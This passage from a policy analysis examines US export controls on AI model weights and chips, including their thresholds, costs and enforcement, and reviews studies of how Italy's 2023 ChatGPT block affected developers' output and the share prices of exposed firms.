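It isn't clear how much the 2018 search contributed to this result. BIS cited the 2018 Act as its legal authority, but the procedure it used dated from 2012. That procedure lets BIS place an item in a temporary category because it may give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage. The item drops off the list after a year unless BIS extends the control or gives the item a permanent entry. BIS can extend the control only if the government proposes a matching one to other countries. BIS planned to propose a control on the software to the Wassenaar Arrangement, and in January 2021 it extended its own control for a year, according to Justia's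 *Bureau of Industry and Security January 6, 2021* (2021).

### Weights above 10^26 operations

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) again tried a numerical threshold. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, dealt mostly with chips, but it also created an entry, 4E091, for the weights of closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with more than 10^26 operations. Scherer's exascale supercomputer would need a little over three years at full speed to perform that many operations. According to *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, BIS had decided that training compute was a reasonable proxy for a model's performance.

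BIS chose to control model weights because other developers can often find a model's basic design and code in public documents, or work them out, but cannot easily reproduce its weights. It also worried that thieves could instantly send stolen weights anywhere. BIS feared that advanced models would help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons and would support powerful cyberattacks.

The control applied to every destination, with exceptions. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an online copy of the regulations, lists the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Companies based in those places could generally receive the weights without a licence. For companies based anywhere else, BIS would refuse a licence by default. A company based in a listed place could also store weights in some other countries, but never China, if the data centre met security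 conditions such as separate storage devices for the weights, limits on how fast data could leave through any connection to those devices, and server rooms without windows. The control also covered weights trained abroad if the developer had used chips subject to American export rules.

However, BIS placed no new restriction on using a model over the internet, so a customer in a country that could not receive the weights could still send the model questions. The control therefore guarded against people who might obtain the weights and remove the model's safeguards, and it left developers to prevent misuse of their online services.

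### The exemption for published weights

BIS exempted published weights. It said this followed its general practice, and it cited a July 2024 report on models with published weights by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which is also part of the Commerce Department. The exemption makes sense for weights already in circulation, because requiring a licence would not remove them.

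But the exemption also covered publishing itself. A developer that needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign company could avoid the control by publishing them for everyone, including every government BIS wanted to exclude. Harithas (2025), writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, called this an "escape hatch" and thought it would push countries outside the favoured group towards open models. That would help China, which was presenting itself as the patron of open-source AI through companies such as DeepSeek.

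Published models also affected which closed models BIS controlled. A closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations was still exempt if its developer had used less computation than it would take to match the best published model on an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. For example, if matching the best published model took 4 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 would need no licence. According to the essay *The Open Weight Paradox*, BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a weaker closed model when a stronger one was free. The essay calls the result a ratchet because more closed models become exempt as open models improve.

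This clause partly solved the problem that had forced officials to keep raising the limits on computers in the 1990s, because the line could move without a new rule. But it moved according to what developers published, regardless of the danger. If a published model could help design a pathogen, a closed model with the same ability might drop off the list. BIS's reasoning would still hold, since controlling the closed model would achieve little, but the control would have ended just as the danger became widespread. The clause also introduced benchmarks, which Marcus objects to, and it compared amounts of training computation rather than the models themselves. On a literal reading, a wastefully trained closed model could stay under control while a better model was free to download.

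BIS expected its controls to leave "the vast majority of AI technology" unaffected. Nobody could test this, because companies did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, and that month BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The formal repeal took another 18 months. BIS had planned to rescind "portions" of the rule, and in February 2026 it sent a follow-up to the White House budget office, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). The National Law Review (2026) reported that the rule BIS released on 16 November 2026 removed 4E091 altogether and was due to take effect three days later. In the meantime, companies had to plan around a control that was still in the regulations but that the government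 had promised not to enforce.

### Can AI be listed?

More than six years passed between the 2018 Act and the control on weights. One explanation is that AI cannot be listed, as one would expect from McGinnis's argument about dangerous research. Another is that Congress gave a vague task to an agency with too few people to carry it out.

Congress gave BIS a vague mandate. It asked for technologies "essential" to national security without naming a harm to prevent, and three months later BIS was asking the public what the key term meant. A staff shortage might explain the delay, though BIS did not cite one in its 2018 or 2020 notices. It does not explain well why the mapping control took the form it did, because writing four detailed technical criteria takes more work than writing "computer vision". A larger staff could have written more entries like it, but each would have covered one kind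 of product, and developers could have redesigned their products to avoid most of them.

But the claim that AI cannot be listed is too strong. Before starting a training run, most developers could have told whether 4E091 might apply. The control ended because a new administration declined to enforce it and wanted what BIS called "a more streamlined framework", not because the definition had failed in use. It is therefore unclear how well the definition would have worked, particularly once developers had a reason to publish weights or to train just under the limit.

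BIS's experience does support a more modest version of the objection. Officials could not write a useful entry for "AI" by naming its methods, and probably would have failed with any number of staff. They did better with things a company can count or inspect, even when those things matched the danger poorly. Of the 11 headings from 2018, "AI chipsets" suited this approach best, because a chip is a physical object with a measurable speed, and BIS had been controlling fast chips since October 2022.

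## US export controls on AI chips

A chip's speed is easy to measure, but BIS has never settled on one definition of a controlled chip. Every year since October 2022 it has changed the technical test, the countries covered or the rules on who may use the chips. Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, prompted some of the changes by designing chips that fell just below the limits. Chinese companies prompted another by renting chips in other countries. The stated purpose of keeping China from using American computing power for weapons, military planning and surveillance has stayed roughly the same.

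### The 2022 test and the chips that passed it

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China if it was both fast and well connected. Exporters measured speed by multiplying the chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of each operation, and the limit was 4,800. The limit on connections was 600 gigabytes a second to and from other chips, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*. BIS included connections because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow links leave the chips idle.

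The limits closely matched the specifications of the A100, Nvidia's leading data-centre chip of 2020. It performed 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a score of 4,992, and its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with links of 400 gigabytes a second, which needed no licence. It later sold a similarly modified version of the much faster H100 in China as the H800. The slower links made large training runs somewhat less efficient, but each chip could calculate as fast as the American version. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

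The rule was also hard to interpret. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered 43 sets of public comments on it. One commenter pointed out that the test counted "operations" without defining the word and that the industry had no consistent definition, and BIS agreed. Another asked whether the control covered network routers, and BIS said it did not. Some exporters thought they might be unable to apply a catch-all clause that extended the control to any fast enough item elsewhere on the control list, and BIS replaced the clause with additions to nine specific entries. Commenters also warned that companies without expert staff would "over-comply" by refusing legal sales.

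Several critics blamed haste, since BIS had issued the rule without a public draft. BIS answered that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts. That is a fair defence of the speed, but BIS then took a year to fix the link-speed limit, which also gave Chinese companies time to buy A800s and H800s.

### TPP and performance density

The October 2023 rule dropped link speed and introduced two new measures.

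Total processing performance (TPP) kept the old formula, speed times bit length, but specified what counts as an operation. Training a model consists mostly of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total, and the rule counts each such step as two operations. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and 989 × 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. On 8-bit numbers it performs 1,979 trillion, and 1,979 × 8 gives 15,832, almost the same. A maker therefore can't lower a chip's TPP by quoting its speed on longer or shorter numbers.

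Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres, counting only the parts made with modern three-dimensional transistors. An H100 measures 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 19. The measure stops designers from avoiding the controls by splitting a powerful chip into smaller ones. If Nvidia had split an A100 into three equal chips, each would have had a third of the TPP, or 1,664, but also a third of the area, so the performance density would have stayed at about 6.

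Under the resulting limits, as reported by Export Compliance Daily, a chip falls under the stricter entry if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. A second entry covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. Exporters could sell some chips in this second entry if they notified BIS and it did not object within 25 days.

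The table applies both tests to Nvidia's published specifications.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link speed (GB/s) | Licence for China, 2022 test | Licence for China, 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | No | No |

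Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 change. The TPP limit for a chip of its density was 2,400, and the H20's TPP was 32 points lower. The chip is a clear example of the National Research Council's 1996 observation that companies design right up to a precise threshold.

The H20 also exposed a weakness in TPP. A model's chips must read its weights from memory to generate each word of an answer, so memory speed often matters more than calculation speed. The H20's memory delivered about 4,000 gigabytes a second, compared with the H100's 3,350, which made the H20 rather good for running models even though it was poor for training them. BIS had written its definition around training, but by 2024 developers were using more and more computation to run models.

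The 2023 limits also covered too much. They included the GeForce RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, and Nvidia made a slightly slower version for China. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) reports that BIS also widened the licence requirement to 43 countries, to stop buyers from passing chips on to China. Companies headquartered in China now needed a licence wherever they took delivery.

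### Memory chips, country caps and the H20

In December 2024 BIS put controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor in an AI chip. Until then it had concentrated on processors, according to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*. The new controls made it harder for Chinese companies to build their own AI chips, but they did not apply to the memory inside a finished H20.

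The AI Diffusion Rule followed a month later and rationed chips as well as controlling model weights. The same 18 partners were exempt, while China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo could expect refusals. All other countries, including India, Israel and Poland, fell into what Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) calls the "middle tier", where each country's total TPP was capped at 790 million through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. A company in one of these countries could get more than six times the country's cap if BIS approved it as a trusted operator.

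Small orders were exempt. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) gives the limit as 26.9 million TPP a year for each recipient, or about 1,700 H100s. The Trump administration never enforced the rule, so there is no evidence on whether national caps would have worked.

In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia by letter that it would need a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory speed or link speed. This effectively banned sales of a chip that Nvidia had been free to export. Other companies had no published threshold to consult. In July the administration said it would grant licences after all, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue from these sales. The rules for the H20 had changed twice within five months, although its specifications had stayed the same.

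### The H200 policy of January 2026

The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. Both chips have a TPP of 15,832, nearly seven times the H20's and over three times the main 2023 limit. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), exporters still need a licence to sell the H200 to China, but officials now decide each application on its merits instead of presuming refusal.

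The policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's competing MI325X has a TPP of 20,919. BIS apparently picked the products it was willing to let China buy and set the limits just above them, much as officials in the 1990s set computer limits by looking at what manufacturers were about to sell. This time, only chips already on sale in the United States in January 2026 qualify, so Nvidia cannot build a new chip to fit under the limits.

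The exporter must show that sales to China will not delay any American order or use up factory capacity that American customers need. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to American customers. If Nvidia had delivered 200,000 H200s in the United States, it could send at most 100,000 to China and Macau. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

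By default, BIS still refuses a licence when a Chinese company wants H200 chips for a data centre outside China. The company therefore has a better chance of getting them in Shanghai than in Kuala Lumpur, although American officials could presumably inspect them more easily in Malaysia.

BIS expected the policy to add 100 licence applications a year and 28.3 hours of paperwork for exporters. This estimate covers only the time spent on forms, not what the laboratory tests and customer checks will cost.

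### Remote access and the rule of November 2026

Chinese companies can use chips without owning them. After 2023, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose quickly among importers of advanced American chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes much of this rise to data centres that rented computing power to Chinese customers. BIS had long advised that selling computing power as a service was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

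BIS released a rule against this practice on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Anyone who supplies advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP of computing power. These are companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule applies to data centres in any foreign country, including allies, but not to those inside the United States, because the chips in them are not exports.

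It takes 758 H100s to exceed the limit of 12 million TPP (758 × 15,832 = 12,000,656), but fewer of Nvidia's newer chips. National Law Review calculates that 334 B200s or 223 B300s would exceed it. Unless BIS raises the limit, the rule will cover smaller customers with each new generation of chips, as happened with computers in the 1990s.

Staying under the threshold would make training a frontier model very slow, but it leaves enough chips to train a good one. Running at full speed, 758 H100s would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, the figure BIS used in its abandoned control on model weights. But DeepSeek reported that its main V3 model took about 2.8 million hours of chip time, which 758 H800s could supply in about five months. A customer within the limit could therefore have trained a model that surprised the industry at the end of 2024. The threshold leaves that gap,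 but it also exempts the thousands of ordinary businesses that rent a few chips.

It is less clear whose use counts towards the 12 million. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to add up the computing power they allocate to each customer group. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the threshold as computing power provided to "companies" from the restricted countries, which could mean all of them together. A data centre with ten small Chinese customers might need a licence under the second reading but not the first.

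BIS anticipated that operators might spread a customer's work over several sites, so it adds up the computing power across "linked data centers", which are separate sites that share resources and workloads "as a unified whole". The link can be digital or physical. Cloud companies routinely move work between buildings, so a large provider may have to treat much of its network as one data centre.

#### Recommender systems and ownership checks

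The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems". According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the operator may use such a system only to sort or recommend commercial goods, services or content, and its makers must have designed it for nothing else. The exemption covers a system that chooses which shoes an online shop shows a customer or which clip a video app plays next, but not one that generates text, pictures or software. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS.

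Here BIS defined the rule's scope by purpose, which it had failed to do in its 2018 list of AI methods. The definition sensibly exempts recommender systems, a large and mostly harmless use of AI. But a chip that runs a recommender system can also train a language model, and BIS can't tell from the chip which it is doing, so it has to rely on reports and customer checks. BIS's text also appears to contradict itself. Katten points out that the introduction gives operators serving recommender systems 90 days before they need a licence, although the rule itself exempts them.

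The chip seller must find out how the foreign data centre screens its customers and be able to give BIS the evidence. To provide that evidence, the data centre has to establish whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls a customer, directly or through other companies. It must also look beyond the customer who signs the contract, because if a Singaporean firm rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company, the Chinese company's use counts. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew about the forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

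Operators also have duties after the chips arrive. If a data centre in Germany buys chips for German customers and two years later rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, BIS treats that change of use as a new transfer, and the operator needs permission even if it had no part in the original import. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold must get a licence within 90 days.

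#### How firm the new line is

BIS also told companies that part of the practice was already illegal. Its 2023 rule required a licence for chips sent abroad "for an entity" based in China. BIS now says that these words always covered a data centre where a Chinese company used more than half of the computing power, and it has urged violators to report themselves. BIS's earlier advice about cloud services gave companies some reason to read the words differently. The same rule had already caused confusion. In Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (2026), lawyers describe guidance from May 2026 in which BIS had to confirm that the rule still applied to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

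The legal basis for the remote-access control is also uncertain. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over cloud services. The bill passed the House but has not become law. If a court decides that BIS needed the bill, it could strike down the remote-access control and leave the older controls on physical chips in place.

The November rule also requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) counts about 45 countries to which exports now need a licence, and says BIS will presume approval for most shipments to the United Arab Emirates.

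BIS places a separate restriction on chip designers to keep Chinese companies from having their own designs made at foreign factories. A factory now needs a licence to ship certain advanced chips unless BIS has approved the designer or the designer meets BIS's criteria for authorisation. Holland & Knight warns that designers in Israel cannot meet those criteria and will face immediate disruption unless they already have approval. Israel is a close American ally with a large chip-design industry, so the restriction appears to cover companies it was not aimed at.

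### What the controls have cost

The broadest measurement comes from *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report by Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and colleagues. It compares the share price movements of American companies whose Chinese customers had come under export controls with the movements expected from the wider market. The suppliers lost about 2.5 percent of their market value, or $857 million for the average company and $130 billion in total. Their profits, employment and bank borrowing also fell.

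The $130 billion is a one-time fall in share values, reflecting investors' expectations of lost profit over many years. The study covered controls on particular Chinese customers in many industries, so the figure does not measure the cost of the AI chip rules. Some of the lost profit went to competitors, and that part is a transfer. The study's most useful finding may be that suppliers also dropped Chinese customers whom no control covered. This fits the commenters' warning about over-compliance, and means a control can cost more than it would if suppliers stopped only the sales it covers.

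Nvidia's accounts give a more direct figure. When the H20 came under a licence requirement in April 2025, the company took a charge of $4.5 billion for chips it had in stock or had promised to buy. It also said it had been unable to ship $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next. The three figures total $15 billion, but that counts part of the loss twice, because the missing sales would have paid for the stock. Nvidia could also still use a little of the stock, and later sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China. All these figures come from Nvidia itself, though the charge at least went through audited accounts.

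Despite its losses from the export controls, Nvidia's revenue rose from $27 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023 to $131 billion two years later and $216 billion the year after that. China, including Hong Kong, accounted for $17 billion of the $131 billion.

Nvidia grew under the controls, but it would have earned more without them. For much of this period it could not make enough of its best chips to meet demand, so it could often sell a chip barred from China to a buyer in the United States, and the controls then cost it little. The H20 was different because Nvidia had designed it for China, and the US government closed that market after the company had paid for the stock. Much of the $4.5 billion is therefore a cost of changing the rule without notice. If the limit had covered the H20 from the start, Nvidia would have lost some sales but would not have been left with stock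 it could not sell.

Opponents also argue that lost sales reduce research. One commenter on the 2022 rule told BIS that American companies often reinvest their Chinese revenue in research and development. The argument is plausible for a company with flat sales, but Nvidia's research spending rose from $7.3 billion to $12.9 billion in the first two years of the controls because its sales elsewhere grew so quickly. Chip companies that did not benefit from the AI boom may have had to cut research, and the New York Fed's finding on profits gives some reason to suspect that they did.

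Nobody has properly measured compliance costs. One commenter claimed that companies would have to review tens of millions of parts and products, but gave BIS no dollar total. Under the law, the government should use export controls only after fully considering their effect on the economy. The law also exempts export-control rules from the usual procedure for new regulations, so BIS prepared no analysis of the H200 policy's effect on small businesses. The November 2026 rule is likely to cost the most to follow because it extends the checks from the chip's buyer to the buyer's customers and their owners.

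### Whether the controls slowed Chinese developers

The benefit of the controls is even harder to measure than the cost. Chinese developers have continued to produce strong models but still trail the best American ones, and both sides cite DeepSeek. Opponents say that the company built an excellent model despite the controls. Supporters reply that it did so on H800s, which were legal for a year because of a faulty definition. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had little reason to exaggerate the success of an American policy, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips.

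The growth of rented computing in Southeast Asia is further evidence that the controls were a real obstacle, since Chinese companies would probably not have gone abroad for chips on that scale if they could have bought enough at home. It also shows that many companies found a way around the controls that American officials had told them was legal.

China's own chips have filled only part of the gap. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. As an official defending the controls, he may have estimated low, but even twice that number would have been small beside Nvidia's output. Commenters had warned BIS in 2022 that the rule would benefit Chinese suppliers, and BIS accepted that it might. The shortage slows Chinese developers over a few years but gives Chinese chipmakers a protected home market over a longer period,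 and nobody yet knows which effect will be larger.

All this evidence is about delay, and none of it separates the effect of the chip rules from other differences between the two countries. Chinese developers had stockpiles, rented chips and smuggled ones, and they had good reason to write more efficient software. The controls seem to have made computing scarcer and more expensive in China but failed to keep its developers from building capable models.

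### Diversion and enforcement

In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimate that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. They relied on press reports and other indirect evidence, so the median is little more reliable than the ends of the range. If the median is about right, smugglers moved enough chips that year to matter to several large developers.

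Prosecutors have brought cases, though for much smaller quantities. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. On the same day, President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200 to China. Both decisions are defensible, since a licensed sale lets officials vet the buyer and count the chips, but the timing probably made the case for strict enforcement harder to explain.

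The largest known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres in Malaysia. It bought Nvidia chips in deals reportedly worth $12 billion, and some of the chips may have gone to China, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Megaspeed says its business is lawful. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) gives the government's account of the case. The Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records. In 2025 officials inspected the company in person and opened a criminal investigation, and by June of that year Nvidia had stopped selling to it. The investigation was still open in November 2026, when the chips were at least a generation old, so even a conviction would come after whoever used them had gained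 most of the military or commercial benefit.

Part of the problem is that BIS has little money for enforcement. Its 2024 budget for all export controls, from machine tools to missiles, was about $191 million. Nvidia's write-down on the H20 was more than 20 times as large. Grunewald and Fist reported that BIS had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia, where much of the chip diversion is thought to take place. Doubling the whole budget would cost less than two percent of what Nvidia earned from China in the year to January 2025, so the claim that governments cannot afford to police chips is weak.

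Politics also affects how the controls are enforced. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports that Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. A better definition of a chip would not have helped if officials were reluctant to use the one they had. When BIS announced the November rule, it credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with directing and writing it, which is unusual for an agency to say about its own regulation.

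That rule will add to BIS's workload. Officials must now judge applications for five more countries and for any data centre with large Chinese customers, wherever it is. They have not published the standards they will apply to the data centres. Existing operators must have their licences by 17 February 2027. Legal 500 notes that BIS has not explained what happens to a data centre that applies in time and gets no answer.

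## Italy's block on ChatGPT in 2023

The measured costs of the chip controls are mostly losses to sellers. Users' losses when a government takes away an AI product are harder to measure, because nobody can observe how those users would have done with it. Italy's block on ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, made an approximate comparison possible. For about four weeks in the spring of 2023, people in Italy lost normal access to the chatbot while people in neighbouring countries kept it. Economists call this a natural experiment, because an outside event, rather than a researcher, divided similar people into two groups.

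### The order and what ended it

On 30 March 2023, the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (Garante Privacy), issued an urgent order telling OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy. The authority ratified the order on 8 April. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), the legal ground was Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which lets a national authority limit or ban the processing of personal data.

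The authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models. It also complained that ChatGPT gave false information about people and that OpenAI did not check users' ages, although the service was meant for people over 13, as Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) later restated. A data breach ten days before the order involved users' conversations and subscribers' payment information, according to *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023) by the Italian news agency AGI.

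OpenAI carried out the block itself by cutting off visitors with Italian internet addresses, and told the authority that it would cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, which tracks media law. Defying the order could have brought a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide sales. In April the authority offered to suspend the order if OpenAI adopted a set of measures by the end of the month (Garante Privacy, *ChatGPT*). OpenAI restored access on 28 April after adding an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training.

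The authority didn't have to define AI because it applied a law about personal data to one company, and it was clear which product the order covered. But the order's scope matched the authority's concerns only loosely. Adults lost the service along with children, while GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, stayed available. Regulators also can't use a privacy law to restrict a model that is dangerous for reasons unrelated to personal data.

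Jeremy Bertomeu, an accounting professor who studied the block, thought the authority had acted rashly. *A cautionary tale* (Savat, 2023) quotes him as saying that it consulted neither the affected parties nor elected officials, and that regulators should weigh costs and benefits first. He has a point about the lack of notice. The American export-control office gave the risk of stockpiling as its reason for skipping a public draft in 2022, but nobody can stockpile access to a chatbot. A few weeks' warning would have let Italian firms prepare, though it would also have prolonged practices that the authority considered illegal.

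### The output of software developers

The best evidence on users comes from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, because it records the time of every public action. The researchers compared how activity changed among users in Italy and in other countries over the same period. If activity rises by 1 percent in Italy and 3 percent elsewhere, the estimated effect of the block is a loss of about 2 percent. This method assumes that activity would have changed equally in both groups without the block.

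*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, April 2023) reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50 percent in the first two business days after the block. The paper compared 1,786 users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France, and measured output by releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can install. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 2.4 percent. The standard error was 0.5 points, so the 95 percent interval covers a relative fall of roughly 10 to 90 percent. The paper found no clear fall in three broader measures of activity, among users without an affiliation, or over the next three business days.

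Kreitmeir and Raschky's 2024 paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, replaces their earlier one and follows a much larger sample of over 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They compared the four working days from 27 to 30 March with those from 3 to 6 April, and counted a user as productive on any day with at least one substantial action, such as adding code. They classed users as "less experienced" if their accounts dated from 2017 or later. This is a rough measure, because a veteran programmer can open a new account.

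The table gives the main results in percentage points. The intervals come from the paper's standard errors. The last column gives the probability of a result at least this large if the block had no effect, corrected for the number of outcomes tested.

| Users and outcome | Average | Change in Italy | 95% interval | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All: productive that day | 23.1 | +0.6 | −0.9 to +2.1 | 0.96 |
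| All: closed an issue (a reported bug or task) | 1.4 | −0.5 | −0.9 to 0.0 | 0.08 |
| Less experienced: productive that day | 23.4 | +1.9 | −0.2 to +4.0 | 0.18 |
| Less experienced: share of proposed changes accepted | 2.6 | +1.2 | +0.5 to +1.9 | Below 0.001 |
| Experienced: productive that day | 22.9 | −0.8 | −2.9 to +1.3 | 0.96 |
| Experienced: closed an issue | 2.0 | −0.8 | −1.5 to 0.0 | 0.11 |

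The block had no detectable overall effect on whether developers got something done, and the interval makes a fall of more than about 4 percent unlikely. Developers did seem to close fewer issues, which is the sort of routine work a chatbot would be expected to help with.

Less experienced users apparently did better without ChatGPT, though the effect peaked two days after the block began and then shrank. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that novices had been losing time to wrong answers they could not recognise. They cite an experiment in which 52 percent of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions contained errors, and readers overlooked the errors 39 percent of the time. They also concede that ChatGPT may simply have distracted users.

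This result calls for caution because the block began in the week before Easter. The researchers ran the same comparison for the week before Easter 2022, when there was no block, and found a rise of 1.6 points in productive days among less experienced users, nearly as large as the 1.9 points in 2023. The 2022 estimate is imprecise and could easily be due to chance, but Italians may also work differently from their neighbours before the holiday. The evidence for an improvement in accepted changes is stronger, because the 2022 figure was less than half the 2023 figure.

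#### How users got around the block

A virtual private network (VPN) can make a connection appear to come from another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky used data on other EU countries to estimate what Italian interest in VPNs would have been without the block. On the first working day, Italy's score on Google's index of VPN searches was 52 percentage points above that estimate, and over the week it averaged 21 points above. The index measures relative search interest, not the share of people searching. Use of Tor bridges, unlisted entry points to a network that hides a user's location, rose by about 9 percent, while ordinary Tor use hardly changed.

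People who searched for a VPN did not necessarily use one, and many employers forbid VPNs on work computers. Still, some people clearly got around the block, which a determined user could do within minutes. The estimates therefore reflect a partial ban, and one that was harder to evade would presumably have had larger effects.

#### A longer study with a different answer

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studied the same four-week block, from eight weeks before it began to four weeks after it ended. It compared GitHub users in Italy with those in France and Portugal, 88,022 in all. Losing ChatGPT reduced productivity, measured by new projects, code saved and proposals to merge code, by 6.4 percent. Developers' use of new programming languages fell by 8.4 percent. When access returned, knowledge sharing, such as reviewing other people's code and discussing problems, rose by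 9.6 percent. The productivity losses were mainly among novices, the group that had seemed to benefit in the four-day study.

Bonabi and colleagues attribute the difference to time. Programmers design, write, test and revise over weeks, so four days may be too short to show the effect of losing ChatGPT. This is plausible, as a novice who works faster for two days without a chatbot may well get stuck in the second week. But if users were finding ways around the block, its effect should have faded over the month. A longer window also captures more unrelated differences between countries. For example, 25 April is a public holiday in Italy and Portugal but a working day in France.

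The two results put the cost to open-source developers between nothing noticeable and about 6 percent of output while the block lasted. Developers took up ChatGPT early, so the higher figure can't be applied to the whole Italian workforce.

### The share prices of exposed firms

Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, studied investors instead. They matched 228 listed Italian firms with 228 firms of similar industry, size and profitability elsewhere in the EU and in Britain. They classed firms in information and in professional, scientific and technical services as those whose work ChatGPT could do or assist, and separated them from the rest. They left out finance because European bank shares were already in turmoil.

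From 31 March to 28 April, shares in exposed Italian firms returned 8.7 percent less than those of their foreign matches, after subtracting the corresponding gap among less exposed firms. Other measures of exposure gave similar results, including one based on how often executives mentioned AI. Small and young firms did worse than large and old ones. The study found no significant change in the Italian market as a whole, so the 8.7 percent figure does not measure an overall fall in Italian shares.

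The result passed sensible checks. It held under several ways of matching firms, and exposed firms had not fallen behind in August 2022, when the rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for Italian government debt. The paper reports the 8.7 percent as statistically significant, but its standard errors treat each firm as separate evidence. Shares in one industry and country tend to move together, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The paper also gives big firms more weight, and the information industry includes telephone companies, so news about one or two of those could have moved the estimate a lot.

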